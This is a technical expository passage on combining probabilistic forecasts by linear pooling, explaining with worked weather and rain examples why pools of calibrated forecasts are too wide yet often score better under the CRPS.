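### Entropy and disagreement

The variance is one case of a more general rule. Any proper score has an entropy, which is low when a forecast is confident. The entropy of F is S(F, F), the expected penalty for reporting F when outcomes come from F. For squared error the entropy is the variance, and for the CRPS it is half the expected distance between two independent draws from F.

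To find the entropy of the pool F̄, let the outcomes come from F̄. An outcome then comes from component i with probability wᵢ, so the pool's expected penalty is Σ wᵢS(F̄, Fᵢ). Each S(F̄, Fᵢ) equals the entropy of Fᵢ plus the extra penalty for reporting F̄ when the truth is Fᵢ, and this extra penalty is the divergence d(F̄, Fᵢ). Therefore

entropy of the pool = Σ wᵢ · (entropy of Fᵢ) + D, where D = Σ wᵢ d(F̄, Fᵢ).

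The divergence of a proper score is never negative, so D is at least zero, and the pool is never sharper than its components are on average.

Krüger knew of earlier published versions only for squared error and the logarithmic score. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) explains that machine-learning researchers use the same identity for strictly proper scores in general. In that field, the components usually come from several neural networks, or from one network with different plausible parameter values.

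Krüger also shows that the pairwise formula for D carries over from the squared L2 distance to every kernel score:

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ d(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

In the gust example, the expected distance between two draws from the same forecast is 1.128, so each forecast has a CRPS entropy of 0.564. Two draws from the mixture are equally likely to come from the same forecast or from different ones, and draws from different forecasts have an expected distance of 3.017. The expected distance between two draws from the mixture is the average of 1.128 and 3.017, which is 2.073, and the mixture's entropy is half of that, 1.036. The pairwise formula gives the same entropy. The Cramér distance between the forecasts is 1.89, a quarter of it is 0.472, and 0.564 + 0.472 = 1.036.

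This D is the same 0.472 that remained after completing the square, so the smallest possible average distance to the two forecasts equals the amount that pooling adds to the entropy. The two match for every proper score, not only the CRPS, because the linear pool always minimizes the average extra penalty Σ wᵢ d(G, Fᵢ). If the forecasts are so different that no single distribution is close to all of them, the closest one is much less confident than they are.

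The CRPS entropy also explains what happens to the intervals of N(0,1) and N(0,9). Integrating Krüger's formula by parts shows that the entropy is half the integral of c · W(c) from c = 0 to 1, where W(c) is the width of the central interval with coverage c. The entropy therefore gives more weight to high-coverage intervals. The mixture can have a narrower 50% interval than its components have on average, but its intervals at other levels must be wide enough to offset this. For these two forecasts, the average component entropy is 1.128 and the mixture's is 1.195.

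The choice of score affects how large the disagreement looks. In the gust example, disagreement accounts for 69% of the mixture's variance but only 46% of its CRPS entropy. Under the logarithmic score, D is 0.527, and for two equally weighted forecasts it can't exceed log 2, or 0.693. Here D measures how much one can learn from a draw from the mixture about which forecast it came from. Once the forecasts no longer overlap, the source of any draw is certain, so moving them further apart doesn't increase D. A percentage share is hard to interpret under this score because, as Krüger points out, the entropy can be negative. For example, a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an entropy of −0.19.

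### Uncertainty within models and between models

The average component variance is uncertainty within the models, which remains even if we know which model to use. Clements (2018), cited by Knüppel and Krüger, describes it as the expected variance of a randomly selected forecaster. The variance of the means is uncertainty between the models, or how much the forecast depends on the choice of model.

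Weather forecasting shows why the second kind matters. In an ensemble built from a single model, the runs differ in their starting conditions and sometimes in their parameter settings. Le Coz and colleagues note that such an ensemble cannot account for uncertainty about how the model is formulated, whereas an ensemble of several models can. Some economic surveys ask each forecaster for a whole distribution, so researchers can compute both terms directly. For one such survey, *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) attributes nine-tenths of the pooled variance to the average individual variance when inflation is at its target.

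In machine learning, the terms usually carry stronger labels. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which the mean of the variances is "aleatoric" uncertainty, due to chance, and the variance of the means is "epistemic" uncertainty, due to lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as the models learn more, and aleatoric uncertainty to be irreducible.

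The between-model variance depends only on differences between the forecast means, so it can be zero even when the forecasters clearly disagree. For example, N(0,1) gives a value above 3 a probability of 0.13%, while N(0,9) gives it 15.9%, more than 100 times as much. Both means are 0, so the variance of their equal-weight mixture is just the average of the two variances, 5, and all of it is in the within-model term.

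The between-model variance also doesn't reflect differences in shape. Suppose one forecaster issues the two-peaked gust mixture and another issues N(8.5, 3.25), which has the same mean and variance. The first forecast gives a gust between 8 and 9 a probability of 13.6% and the second gives it 21.8%, but the between-model variance is again zero.

Under the CRPS, D reflects both differences, but only weakly. For N(0,1) and N(0,9) it is 0.067, about the same as for two forecasts with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. Resin and colleagues' split between location and spread would assign all of it to spread. For the two gust forecasts with different shapes, D is only about 0.002. A small D under the CRPS therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecasts give similar probabilities to a particular event.

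The two measures also respond differently when every forecast becomes less certain. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) simulated an ensemble whose predicted means varied evenly between −1 and 1. They raised the range of its predicted variances from 1–2 to 2–3 and expected every measure of uncertainty to increase. But the between-model measures for squared error stayed the same, and most of those for other scores fell.

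If the standard deviations of both gust forecasts double to 2, the variance of the means is still 2.25, but D under the CRPS drops from 0.472 to 0.291, because wider forecasts overlap more. Fishkov and colleagues prefer a measure that stays the same in this case. But two wide forecasts with centres 3 apart contradict each other less than two narrow ones do, and a measure of disagreement between whole distributions should probably reflect that.

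Measures from different papers aren't always directly comparable. One of Fishkov and colleagues' measures averages the divergence over all ordered pairs of models, which counts each pair twice and gives 2D. In the gust example with squared error, that measure would be 4.5 instead of 2.25.

The claim that within-model uncertainty is irreducible is harder to defend, as an example from Knüppel and Krüger shows. Suppose the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, where the three parts are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first forecaster sees only X₁ and correctly issues N(X₁, 2), while the second sees only X₂ and correctly issues N(X₂, 2). The within-model variance is 2, but half of it is uncertainty about a number that the other forecaster knows. Somebody who saw both numbers would issue a forecast with variance 1. With equal weights, the between-model term is ¼(X₁ − X₂)², which averages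 0.5, so it doesn't measure the reducible variance of 1 either.

Alamri and colleagues discuss a similar objection from Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), that what counts as reducible depends on what may change. More data, a larger model and an extra input variable can each remove a different part of the uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues conclude that such measures follow from the choice of model and score, so there is no need to debate them as basic quantities. They also derive a decomposition with a third term, the discrepancy between the model's forecast and the true distribution. The entropy split omits this term, which generally can't be computed without knowing the true distribution.

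Agreement among the models is limited evidence that their forecast is right, because the between-model term covers only differences among the models in the pool. If they all share a mistake, such as the same faulty input data, their means can coincide, making the term zero. The pool will then be as narrow as its components and centred on the wrong value. The labels "within" and "between" accurately describe the arithmetic and are safer than "irreducible" and "reducible".

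### Why more forecasts don't remove the extra width

A mixture does not generally narrow as it includes more forecasts, although averages usually become more precise as they include more items. For point forecasts, Wang and colleagues' review reports an early finding by Makridakis and Winkler (1983) that including more methods in a simple average improved its accuracy.

Suppose that each forecast has variance 1 and that the means of the forecasts are independent draws from a population with variance τ². With n equally weighted forecasts, the variance of the pool's mean is τ²/n, so the centre of the pool does settle down. The expected variance of the means around that centre, however, is (1 − 1/n)τ², which increases with n. If τ² is 4.5, two forecasts have an expected squared gap of 9, as in the gust example:

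| Number of forecasts | Variance of the pool's mean | Expected between-model variance | Expected variance of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.225 | 4.275 | 5.275 |
| Very many | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The pool's width includes the scatter among forecasts, and adding forecasts gives a more accurate picture of that scatter in the population. The same pattern holds for every kernel score. If all pairs of forecasts have the same divergence d, a formula in one of Krüger's proofs gives D = ½(1 − 1/n)d, which rises from d/4 for two forecasts towards d/2. Wu and Griffin observe that people usually combine forecasts for their diversity, which also inflates the spread.

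Adding a forecast can still narrow the pool. If a third forecast with variance 1 joins the two gust forecasts and each gets a weight of one third, the variance falls only if the new mean is within about 1.84 of the current mean of 8.5. A forecast of N(8.5,1) lowers the variance from 3.25 to 2.5, and a forecast of N(13,1) raises it to 7. Adding a second copy of each existing forecast leaves the pool unchanged.

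More runs of the same weather model don't remove the extra spread either, as long as the model keeps its weight in the pool. They estimate that model's distribution more accurately, but they don't change how far it is from the other models' distributions.

The between-model term shrinks when the forecasts move closer together or when weight shifts towards one of them. If the forecasters in the example with X₁ and X₂ told each other what they saw, both would issue N(X₁ + X₂, 1), and the variance of the pool would fall from an average of 2.5 to 1. Pooling the forecasts without sharing the data can't achieve this, however many forecasters each see only one of the two numbers.

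## Does pooling calibrated forecasts give a calibrated forecast?

A linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is almost never calibrated. It is generally too wide for the outcomes that occur. In the earlier example with Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, one forecaster sees only X₁, the other sees only X₂, and both are calibrated. The variance of their equal-weight pool averages 2.5. But the outcome differs from the pool's mean by (X₁ + X₂)/2 + U, which has a variance of only 1.5, so the pool's average variance is two-thirds too large.

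### Spread and dispersion

We can't judge from its spread alone whether a forecast is too wide. We need its dispersion, which Gneiting and Ranjan measure by the variance of the PIT, with 1/12 (0.083) as the neutral value. The lowest possible value is 0, when the outcome always lands at the same quantile of the forecast. The highest is 1/4, when the outcome lands beyond one end of the forecast half the time and beyond the other end half the time.

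Two forecasts can have the same spread and different dispersion. In the simulation with 10,000 rounds, the climatological forecaster always issued N(0,2) and was calibrated. If a forecaster who knows the round's mean μ issues N(μ,2), the spread is the same, but the PIT variance is 0.054 because a variance of 2 is too large for someone who knows μ.

Bias can also lower the PIT variance. If gusts follow N(7,1) and every forecast is N(10,1), nearly all the PIT values are close to 0, so their variance is tiny. The forecast then counts as overdispersed, although its width is right and its centre is wrong, so it makes sense to check the mean of the PIT too. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) does this for forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and parts of Fennoscandia, comparing the mean with 0.5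 and the standard deviation with 1/√12, or about 0.289.

### Why averaging lowers the variance of the PIT

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, gave a theoretical argument that linearly combining well-calibrated distributions can only worsen calibration. Hora's proof used Fourier analysis and covered two density forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the counterpart for the probability of a single event, showing that any weighted average of distinct calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. Gneiting and Ranjan then found a much shorter proof of Hora's result that also shows the direction of the error and works for any number of forecasts of any real-valued quantity, including counts and rainfall amounts.

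Their theorem is about a linear pool with strictly positive weights, in which no two components are always identical. It has three parts:

- The pool is at least as dispersed as the least dispersed component. In other words, its PIT variance is no higher than the highest PIT variance among the components.
- If the PIT of every component ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1, a condition they call regularity, the pool is strictly more dispersed than the least dispersed component.
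- If the components are regular and neutrally dispersed, the pool is overdispersed.

Calibrated forecasts have uniform PITs, so they satisfy both conditions of the third part.

The proof starts from the fact that the pool's PIT is the weighted average of the components' PITs. If Zᵢ = Fᵢ(Y) is the PIT of component i, then the pool's PIT is

Z = F(Y) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(Y) = Σ wᵢZᵢ.

The variance of a weighted sum is

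var(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ).

No covariance can exceed the largest of the variances, and the products wᵢwⱼ add up to 1, so var(Z) can't exceed the largest variance either, which proves the first part. var(Z) equals the largest variance only if all the PITs are perfectly correlated, so that Zᵢ = aZⱼ + b for some a > 0. If both range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, a must be 1 and b must be 0, so the PITs are identical. Gneiting and Ranjan conclude that the forecasts would then be identical too, contrary to the assumption. The third part is the special case in which every component has a variance of 1/12.

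Identical PITs do not imply identical forecasts, because they only require the forecasts' CDFs to agree at the outcome. Suppose the outcome is always 0 and μ varies from day to day as N(0,1). One forecaster issues N(μ,1) and another issues N(2μ,4). Both PITs equal Φ(−μ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF, so they are identical and uniform, and the pool's PIT is uniform too. The second and third parts of the theorem therefore have exceptions, but they all require the forecasts' CDFs to meet exactly at the outcome every time, which I would not expect in practice.

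The pool is more overdispersed when the PITs are less correlated. For two calibrated forecasts with equal weights and a PIT correlation of r, the variance of the pool's PIT is (1 + r)/24. In the example with X₁, X₂ and U, r is 0.48 because neither forecaster observes U, and the variance is 0.062. If we drop U, so that Y = X₁ + X₂, the forecasters issue N(X₁,1) and N(X₂,1), and their errors are independent. The PITs are then also independent, and the variance is 1/24, or 0.042. In this case, the histogram of the pool's PIT is a triangle that peaks in the middle. The pool's 50% intervals contain the outcome 75% of the time, and its 90% intervals contain it 99% of the time.

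For n calibrated forecasts with equal weights and the same correlation r between every pair, the variance is

(1/12) · (r + (1 − r)/n).

The variance of the pool's probability integral transform (PIT) falls as the number of forecasts grows and levels off at r/12. Adding calibrated forecasts therefore makes the pool's calibration worse, though each addition has a smaller effect than the one before. Five forecasts produce 80% of the drop that an unlimited number would.

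The same drop in PIT variance helps if the forecasters are overconfident, because their PIT variance starts out too high. Hora showed with data from training exercises that an equally weighted pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. Calibration improved rapidly as the pool grew from one expert to five or six and modestly after that, about as we would expect from the formula.

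The PIT is defined for a single real-valued quantity, so this argument doesn't cover joint forecasts of several quantities. Krüger's version does, and it holds for every kernel score. He calls a forecast realistic if its average score equals its average entropy, and underconfident if its average score is better than that. The entropy is the expected score when the outcome is drawn from the forecast itself. If all the components are realistic and the weights are fixed, the pool is underconfident by exactly twice the average disagreement, 2E(D), because its entropy is higher than the components' weighted average by D and its actual score is better than theirs by D. In the example with X₁, X₂ and U, the average D is 0.5, so the pool's variance exceeds its mean squared error by 1.

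### Two forecasters who both say 70%

A yes/no event such as rain shows the problem. Suppose 100 of 200 days are rainy, and each of two forecasters has a signal that points to rain on 70% of the rainy days and 30% of the dry ones. Given the weather, the two signals are independent. Each forecaster says 70% when their signal points to rain and 30% otherwise. Both are calibrated, because it rains on 70 of the 100 days when a given forecaster says 70%, and on 30 of the 100 days when that forecaster says 30%.

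| Reports | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% | 58 | 49 | 84% | 70% |
| One says 70%, the other 30% | 84 | 42 | 50% | 50% |
| Both say 30% | 58 | 9 | 16% | 30% |

When both forecasters say 70%, the pool is also 70%, because it is an average of their forecasts. But each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks, and their combined evidence supports 84%.

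Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the rule that is correct here. For two calibrated reports p₁ and p₂ that start from an even prior and rest on independent evidence, the combined probability is

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

With two forecasts of 0.7, this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. It is the same as multiplying the odds, since 7 to 3 times 7 to 3 is 49 to 9.

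If two forecasters both report a 70% chance of rain from the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the combined forecast should be 70%. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the combined odds are the product of the two reported odds times (1 − π)/π, where π is the prior probability of rain. If it rains on 70% of days, neither forecaster learned anything, and the answer is still 70%. If it rains on 20% of days, both found strong evidence for rain, and the answer is 96%. If it rains on 90% of days, both found evidence against rain, and the answer is 38%.

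Averaging is correct, however, when each report describes one of several alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, and the chance of rain is 70% if it passes north and 30% if it passes south. The chance of rain is then 50%. The 70% and 30% are conditional on the storm's path, which nobody knows yet, and neither is a calibrated forecast based on partial evidence about the day.

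### Why no set of weights is right

Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal if it is the true distribution of the outcome given what the forecaster knows. Different forecasts can be ideal at once, like those of the two rain forecasters. The best way to combine them would be to issue one ideal forecast based on all the forecasters' information. Dawid and colleagues explained in 1995 that this is almost always impossible because there is too much data, companies keep it confidential, or experts can't say what their judgment rests on. The best realistic goal is the true distribution of the outcome given all the forecasts.

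Gneiting and Ranjan call a combination formula coherent if it reaches this goal in at least one situation where the forecasts are ideal and not all the same. Even this weak requirement fails for every linear pool with strictly positive weights. They prove this by contradiction. If the pool were the true distribution given all the forecasts, it would be ideal and so have a PIT variance of 1/12. But ideal components are calibrated, so by the theorem the pool is overdispersed, with a PIT variance below 1/12.

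We can also prove this without the PIT, which avoids the exceptions to the theorem. Consider the 100 days on which the first rain forecaster says 70%. It rains on 70 of them, so a correct combined forecast must average 70% over those days. The correct forecast gives 84% on 58 of the days and 50% on the other 42, which averages about 70%. The linear pool gives 70% on the 58 days and 50% on the 42, which averages 61.6%, so we know it is wrong without looking at the outcomes.

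The general argument is similar. Let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated probabilities of the same event, and let p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. If p were the true probability given both reports, it would average p₁ over the occasions when the first forecaster reports p₁. That implies E(p·p₁) = E(p₁²), and in the same way E(p·p₂) = E(p₂²). Adding these with weights w and 1 − w gives

E(p²) = wE(p₁²) + (1 − w)E(p₂²).

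But multiplying out the square of p shows that

p² = wp₁² + (1 − w)p₂² − w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)².

Both can hold only if E(p₁ − p₂)² is zero, so the two forecasters must always agree. The same argument covers full distributions when applied to the event "the outcome is x or less" for every x, and it extends to more than two forecasters.

More information makes correct probabilities move further from the long-run average, and averaging pulls them back towards it. In one of Gneiting and Ranjan's examples, we can write down the combination that is right. The probability of an event is Φ(ω₁ + ω₂), where ω₁ and ω₂ are independent and normal with mean 0, and each forecaster sees one of them. If both have variance 1, the correct combined probability is

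Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(p₁) + √2 · Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This formula is linear after a transformation, but both weights are above 1. If both forecasters say 70%, the correct combined probability is 93%. The same reports gave 84% in the rain example because the evidence there had a different structure.

Gneiting and Ranjan acknowledge that coherence has limited practical relevance because real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. Their result shows that a linear pool of ideal forecasts cannot be exactly right, but a pool can still be better than each of its components, as it was in their simulation.

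### The size of the effect in a simulation

Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who share some information. The outcome is

Y = X₀ + X₁ + X₂ + 1.1·X₃ + ε,

where X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃ and ε are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All three forecasters see X₀, which stands for public information. Each also sees one of the other X's and issues the correct distribution given what they know. The first issues N(X₀ + X₁, 3.21), for example. The third has the sharpest forecast, because X₃ has the largest effect on the outcome.

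They chose the pool's weights by optimizing the logarithmic score on 500 training cases, which gave the three forecasters 0.21, 0.25 and 0.53. These are the results on 500 separate test cases, where the root mean variance is the square root of a forecast's average variance, and a lower logarithmic score is better:

| Forecast | PIT variance | Root mean variance | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
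| First forecaster | 0.081 | 1.79 | 2.018 |
| Second forecaster | 0.086 | 1.79 | 2.022 |
| Third forecaster | 0.085 | 1.73 | 1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | 1.922 |

The components' PIT variances differ from 0.083 only by chance, but the pool's is clearly lower. The PITs of the first two forecasters have a correlation of 0.67, and each has a correlation of 0.63 with the third. With these correlations and the estimated weights, the formula for var(Z) in the proof gives a variance of 0.065 for the pool's PIT.

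The pool was also wider than any of the forecasts in it, with a standard deviation of 1.94, although it drew on more information than any one of them. The model's equations imply that the pool's mean has a root mean square error of only 1.56. Someone who saw only the three forecasts, but knew how the forecasters' information overlapped, could issue a correct forecast with a standard deviation of 1.43, and someone who saw all four X's could issue one with a standard deviation of 1.

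The pool still had a better logarithmic score than any component, because pooling also brings the centre of the forecast closer to the outcome on average. Corrected, narrower pools scored even better in the same simulation. Its forecasters are ideal by construction, so it shows how much width pooling adds when no overconfidence offsets it.

### How far calibration alone can go

The better answers so far, such as the 84% and the standard deviation of 1.43, require knowing how the forecasters' information overlaps. Statisticians usually assume a parametric model for this overlap, but several papers from 2026 assume much less.

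Suppose we know only that both rain forecasters are calibrated and how often each pair of reports occurs. Let a be the frequency of rain when both say 70%, and b the frequency when the first says 70% and the second says 30%. The first forecaster is calibrated, so 58a + 42b = 70. The other reports give similar equations, and no frequency can be below 0 or above 1. These conditions put a between 69% and 100%. The linear pool's 70% is almost at the bottom of that range, and the 84% is near the middle.

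Sometimes calibration alone determines the true frequencies. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with a long period divided into three equal parts. The first expert reports a 1/3 chance of rain in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. The second expert reports 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the other two. If both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first part, because the second expert reports 2/3 only then, and likewise on 2/3 of the days in the last part. The first expert's 1/3 is an average over the first two parts, so it can't rain at all in the middle part. The equally weighted linear pool gives 1/3 in the middle part instead of 0, and 1/2 in the other two parts instead of 2/3.

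When several answers are consistent with calibration, Guo and colleagues choose the decisions with the highest guaranteed payoff across all of them. They show that a linear program can find these decisions, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single expert, but sometimes no higher. In one example, a decision-maker who knows the structure of the experts' information earns 1.67 per day on average, while the guaranteed payoff is 1.64, the same as from following the better of the two experts.

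Guo and colleagues look for good decisions, while Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, look for a calibrated forecaster. They assume that we know the possible states of the world, such as types of patient, how common each one is, and what each expert reports in it. Their example has three equally likely states. One expert reports 0.3 in the first two and 0.7 in the third, and the other reports 0.1 in the first and 0.6 in the last two. If both experts are calibrated, the event's probabilities in the three states must be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. An equal-weight linear pool would give 0.2, 0.45 and 0.65, which is again too close to the middle.

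Tang and Zhang require the new forecaster to be at least as useful as a chosen expert for every possible decision. For calibrated forecasters, this means the new reports must have the same average as the expert's and be at least as spread out. If the new forecaster may randomize, so that two identical patients can get different reports, an efficient algorithm finds a forecaster that can't be improved with the available information. If identical patients must get identical reports, the problem is NP-hard, even with only two experts, one of whom always reports the long-run average.

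All of these methods need a record of how the experts' reports occur together. With only one set of reports, very little can be guaranteed. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) considers the worst case over every prior and every correlation between the experts' information. In that worst case, even the best rule does worse by exactly 1/4 than a forecaster who knows the whole information structure. Under squared error, always reporting 50% has the same guarantee.

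## Why can a pool that is too wide score better, and when is its width right?

In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the linear pool of calibrated forecasts was too wide but scored better than every forecast in it. For kernel scores such as the CRPS, where lower is better, the disagreement D explains both facts. It raises the pool's entropy above the average entropy of its components and lowers the pool's score below their average score by the same amount, whatever the outcome.

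### The score identity

The CRPS is the squared distance between the forecast CDF and a step at the outcome. Completing the square gave, for any candidate g,

Σ wᵢ‖g − Fᵢ‖² = ‖g − F̄‖² + D.

If g is the step at the outcome y, every distance from g becomes a CRPS, and rearranging gives

CRPS(F̄, y) = Σ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, y) − D.

Le Coz and colleagues derive this formula for the CRPS, and Krüger proves it for every kernel score. The general proof uses the form S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′). The first term is an expected value under the forecast, so the pool's first term is the weighted average of the components' first terms. The second term is the entropy, which is higher for the pool than the weighted average of the components' entropies by D. The score subtracts the entropy, so the pool's score is lower than the weighted average of the components' scores by D.

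For a weather ensemble, this means that pooling leaves the members' average distance from the outcome unchanged but increases their average distance from one another. The CRPS subtracts half of the average distance between members. Widening a single forecast also moves its draws apart, but it usually moves them away from the outcome too, so it doesn't guarantee a better score.

For the forecasts N(7,1) and N(10,1), D is 0.472, and the CRPS for three possible gusts is:

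| Gust | N(7,1) | N(10,1) | Average of the two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.44 | 5.44 | 3.94 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 2.44 | 1.34 | 0.86 |
| 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The last two columns always differ by 0.472, apart from rounding. The mixture always scores better than the two forecasts do on average, but it beats the better of the two only if the gust is between about 7.9 and 9.1. In most cases, someone who knew in advance which forecast would score better should use that one instead of the mixture.

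Knüppel and Krüger trace the squared-error version to Engle (1983) and note that Page calls it the "prediction diversity theorem". Allen and colleagues proved that under any kernel score the pool is never worse than its average component, but they left open how the choice of kernel affects the size of the gain. Krüger's identity answers that question, because the gain is D, measured with the same kernel.

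Under the logarithmic score, the pool also never scores worse than its components do on average, but the gain depends on the outcome. At a gust of 8.5, both forecasts and the mixture have the same density, so the gain is zero. At a gust of 7, the gain is 1.57.

### The balance between overconfidence and disagreement

A forecast's overconfidence is its average score minus its average entropy, or, for squared error, its mean squared error minus its average variance. Pooling lowers the average score and raises the average entropy, each by the average disagreement E(D). With fixed weights, then,

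overconfidence of the pool = average overconfidence of the components − 2E(D).

The pool's width is right when the components' average overconfidence equals 2E(D). The pool is still too narrow if they are more overconfident than that, and too wide if they are less so, as when they are calibrated but disagree.

The example with Y = X₁ + X₂ + U can show all three results. The forecasters centre their forecasts on X₁ and X₂ as before, but each now states a variance v, which may differ from the correct value of 2. Their mean squared errors are still 2, the average disagreement is 0.5, and the pool's mean squared error is 1.5. The pool's average variance is v + 0.5. These are the results for three values of v:

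| Variance each forecaster states | Pool's average variance | Pool's mean squared error | Variance of the pool's PIT | CRPS of each forecaster | CRPS of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.062 | 0.798 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.085 | 0.818 | 0.701 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.107 | 0.863 | 0.717 |

In the first row, the forecasters are calibrated and the pool is too wide. In the second row, each forecaster allows for U but leaves out the uncertainty in the other forecaster's number. Each is overconfident by 2 − 1 = 1, which equals 2E(D), so the pool's width is right. In the third row, each is overconfident by 1.5, so the pool is too narrow.

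The forecasters who state a variance of 1 would each score better if they stated the correct variance of 2, but their pool would score slightly worse.

Whether the pool's width is right also depends on the score. In the second row, the pool's variance matches its squared error, but its CRPS entropy averages 0.681 while its CRPS averages 0.701, so by CRPS the pool is very slightly too narrow. Its PIT variance of 0.085, just above the neutral 0.083, also suggests this.

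A pool whose width is correct on average can still be too narrow or too wide on a given occasion. In the second row, the pool's variance is 1 + ¼(X₁ − X₂)². Its error, (X₁ + X₂)/2 + U, is independent of X₁ − X₂, so the error's variance is 1.5 however far apart the forecasters' centres are. When the forecasters agree exactly, the pool's variance is only 1. When their centres are 3 apart, it is 3.25, more than twice what it should be.

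Knüppel and Krüger prove a general version of this. If the forecast means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimize the mean squared error, disagreement is uncorrelated with the pool's squared error. Disagreement then widens the pool and adds noise to its variance. Under other weights, disagreement can help predict the squared error. For example, if a very accurate forecast and a poor one have equal weights, a large gap between them means that the poor forecast has pulled the pool far from the accurate one, so a large error is more likely.

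### Three calibrated forecasters

Krüger gives an example with three forecasters and the outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + ε. In its simplest scenario, the X's are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise ε has a variance of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and all the forecasters know which. Each forecaster also sees one of the X's and issues the correct distribution of Y given what they know, N(Xᵢ, 3) or N(Xᵢ, 4).

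The forecasters' variances average 3.5, and so do their squared errors. With equal weights, the average disagreement E(D) is 2/3. The pool's expected variance is therefore 3.5 + 2/3 = 25/6, or about 4.17, and its expected squared error is 3.5 − 2/3 = 17/6, or about 2.83. The variance exceeds the squared error by 4/3, which is 2E(D).

Krüger simulated 100,000 test cases of this scenario and found these average scores:

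| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 1.05 |
| Linear pool with equal weights | 0.96 |
| Quantile averaging with equal weights | 0.95 |
| True distribution given all three forecasts | 0.68 |

The pool scores better than the single forecasts, even though they are calibrated and it isn't. Krüger's formulas for normal forecasts give an average disagreement of about 0.095 under the CRPS. The pool's entropy therefore averages about 1.15, so the pool scores much better than its width implies.

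The excess width worsens the pool's score only slightly. A normal distribution with the pool's mean and the right variance would have an average CRPS of 0.946, compared with 0.958 for the pool. Most of the gap to 0.68 comes from the pool's centre. The pool's mean is a third of X₁ + X₂ + X₃, while the best mean is the whole sum. Averaging gives a better centre than using only one of the X's, but it leaves the forecast much too close to the long-run average of 0.

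### Why the best weights give the most underconfident pool

If all the components have the same expected score, then by the identity the pool's expected score is that score minus E(D), so the best fixed weights maximize E(D). If the components are also calibrated, the pool's underconfidence is 2E(D), so the same weights make the pool most underconfident. In Krüger's simplest scenario, these are the equal weights.

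A pool that is too wide can score better than a calibrated forecast, even under a proper score. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and no linear pool in this example is the true distribution. Putting all the weight on one forecaster would restore calibration, but the forecast would then use only one of the three X's and score 1.05. Spreading the weight brings the centre closer to the outcome, and this improves the score more than the extra width worsens it.

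Krüger gives two conditions that together make equal weights optimal for a kernel score:

- All the forecasts have the same expected score.
- Every pair of forecasts has the same expected divergence d.

Under the second condition, E(D) is d times the sum of wᵢwⱼ over all pairs, which equals ½(1 − Σ wᵢ²)d. This is largest when the sum of the squared weights is smallest, which happens when the weights are equal. With two forecasts there is only one pair, so the second condition holds automatically. Equal weights are therefore best for two equally good forecasts, however similar or different they are.

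With three forecasts, the second condition can easily fail. If two of the three calibrated forecasters saw the same X, their forecasts would be identical, and the best weights would be ¼ for each of those two and ½ for the third. Equal weights would count the duplicated information twice.

Krüger's other scenarios relax the first condition. When the third forecaster's expected CRPS is about 12% lower than that of the other two, the equal-weight pool still scores better than the third forecaster, at about 0.98 against 1.03. When it is about 30% lower, the pool scores worse, at 1.09 against 1.01. The two weaker forecasters each have an expected CRPS of about 1.43 in that scenario, and their average with the third forecaster's is 1.29. The pool's expected CRPS is 0.20 lower than this average but still higher than the best forecaster's.

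In the last scenario, estimating the weights from 125 past training cases lowered the pool's CRPS to 0.98. But when equal weights were optimal, estimating the weights from 16 cases gave a CRPS of 0.99, worse than the 0.96 from equal weights.

Krüger also computed the best possible weights for each case, which favour whichever forecasts are closest to the true distribution at the time. These weights reached about 0.81, but computing them requires knowing that distribution. A practical version, which predicts each forecast's score from the current disagreements and entropies, reached only 0.97 to 0.98.

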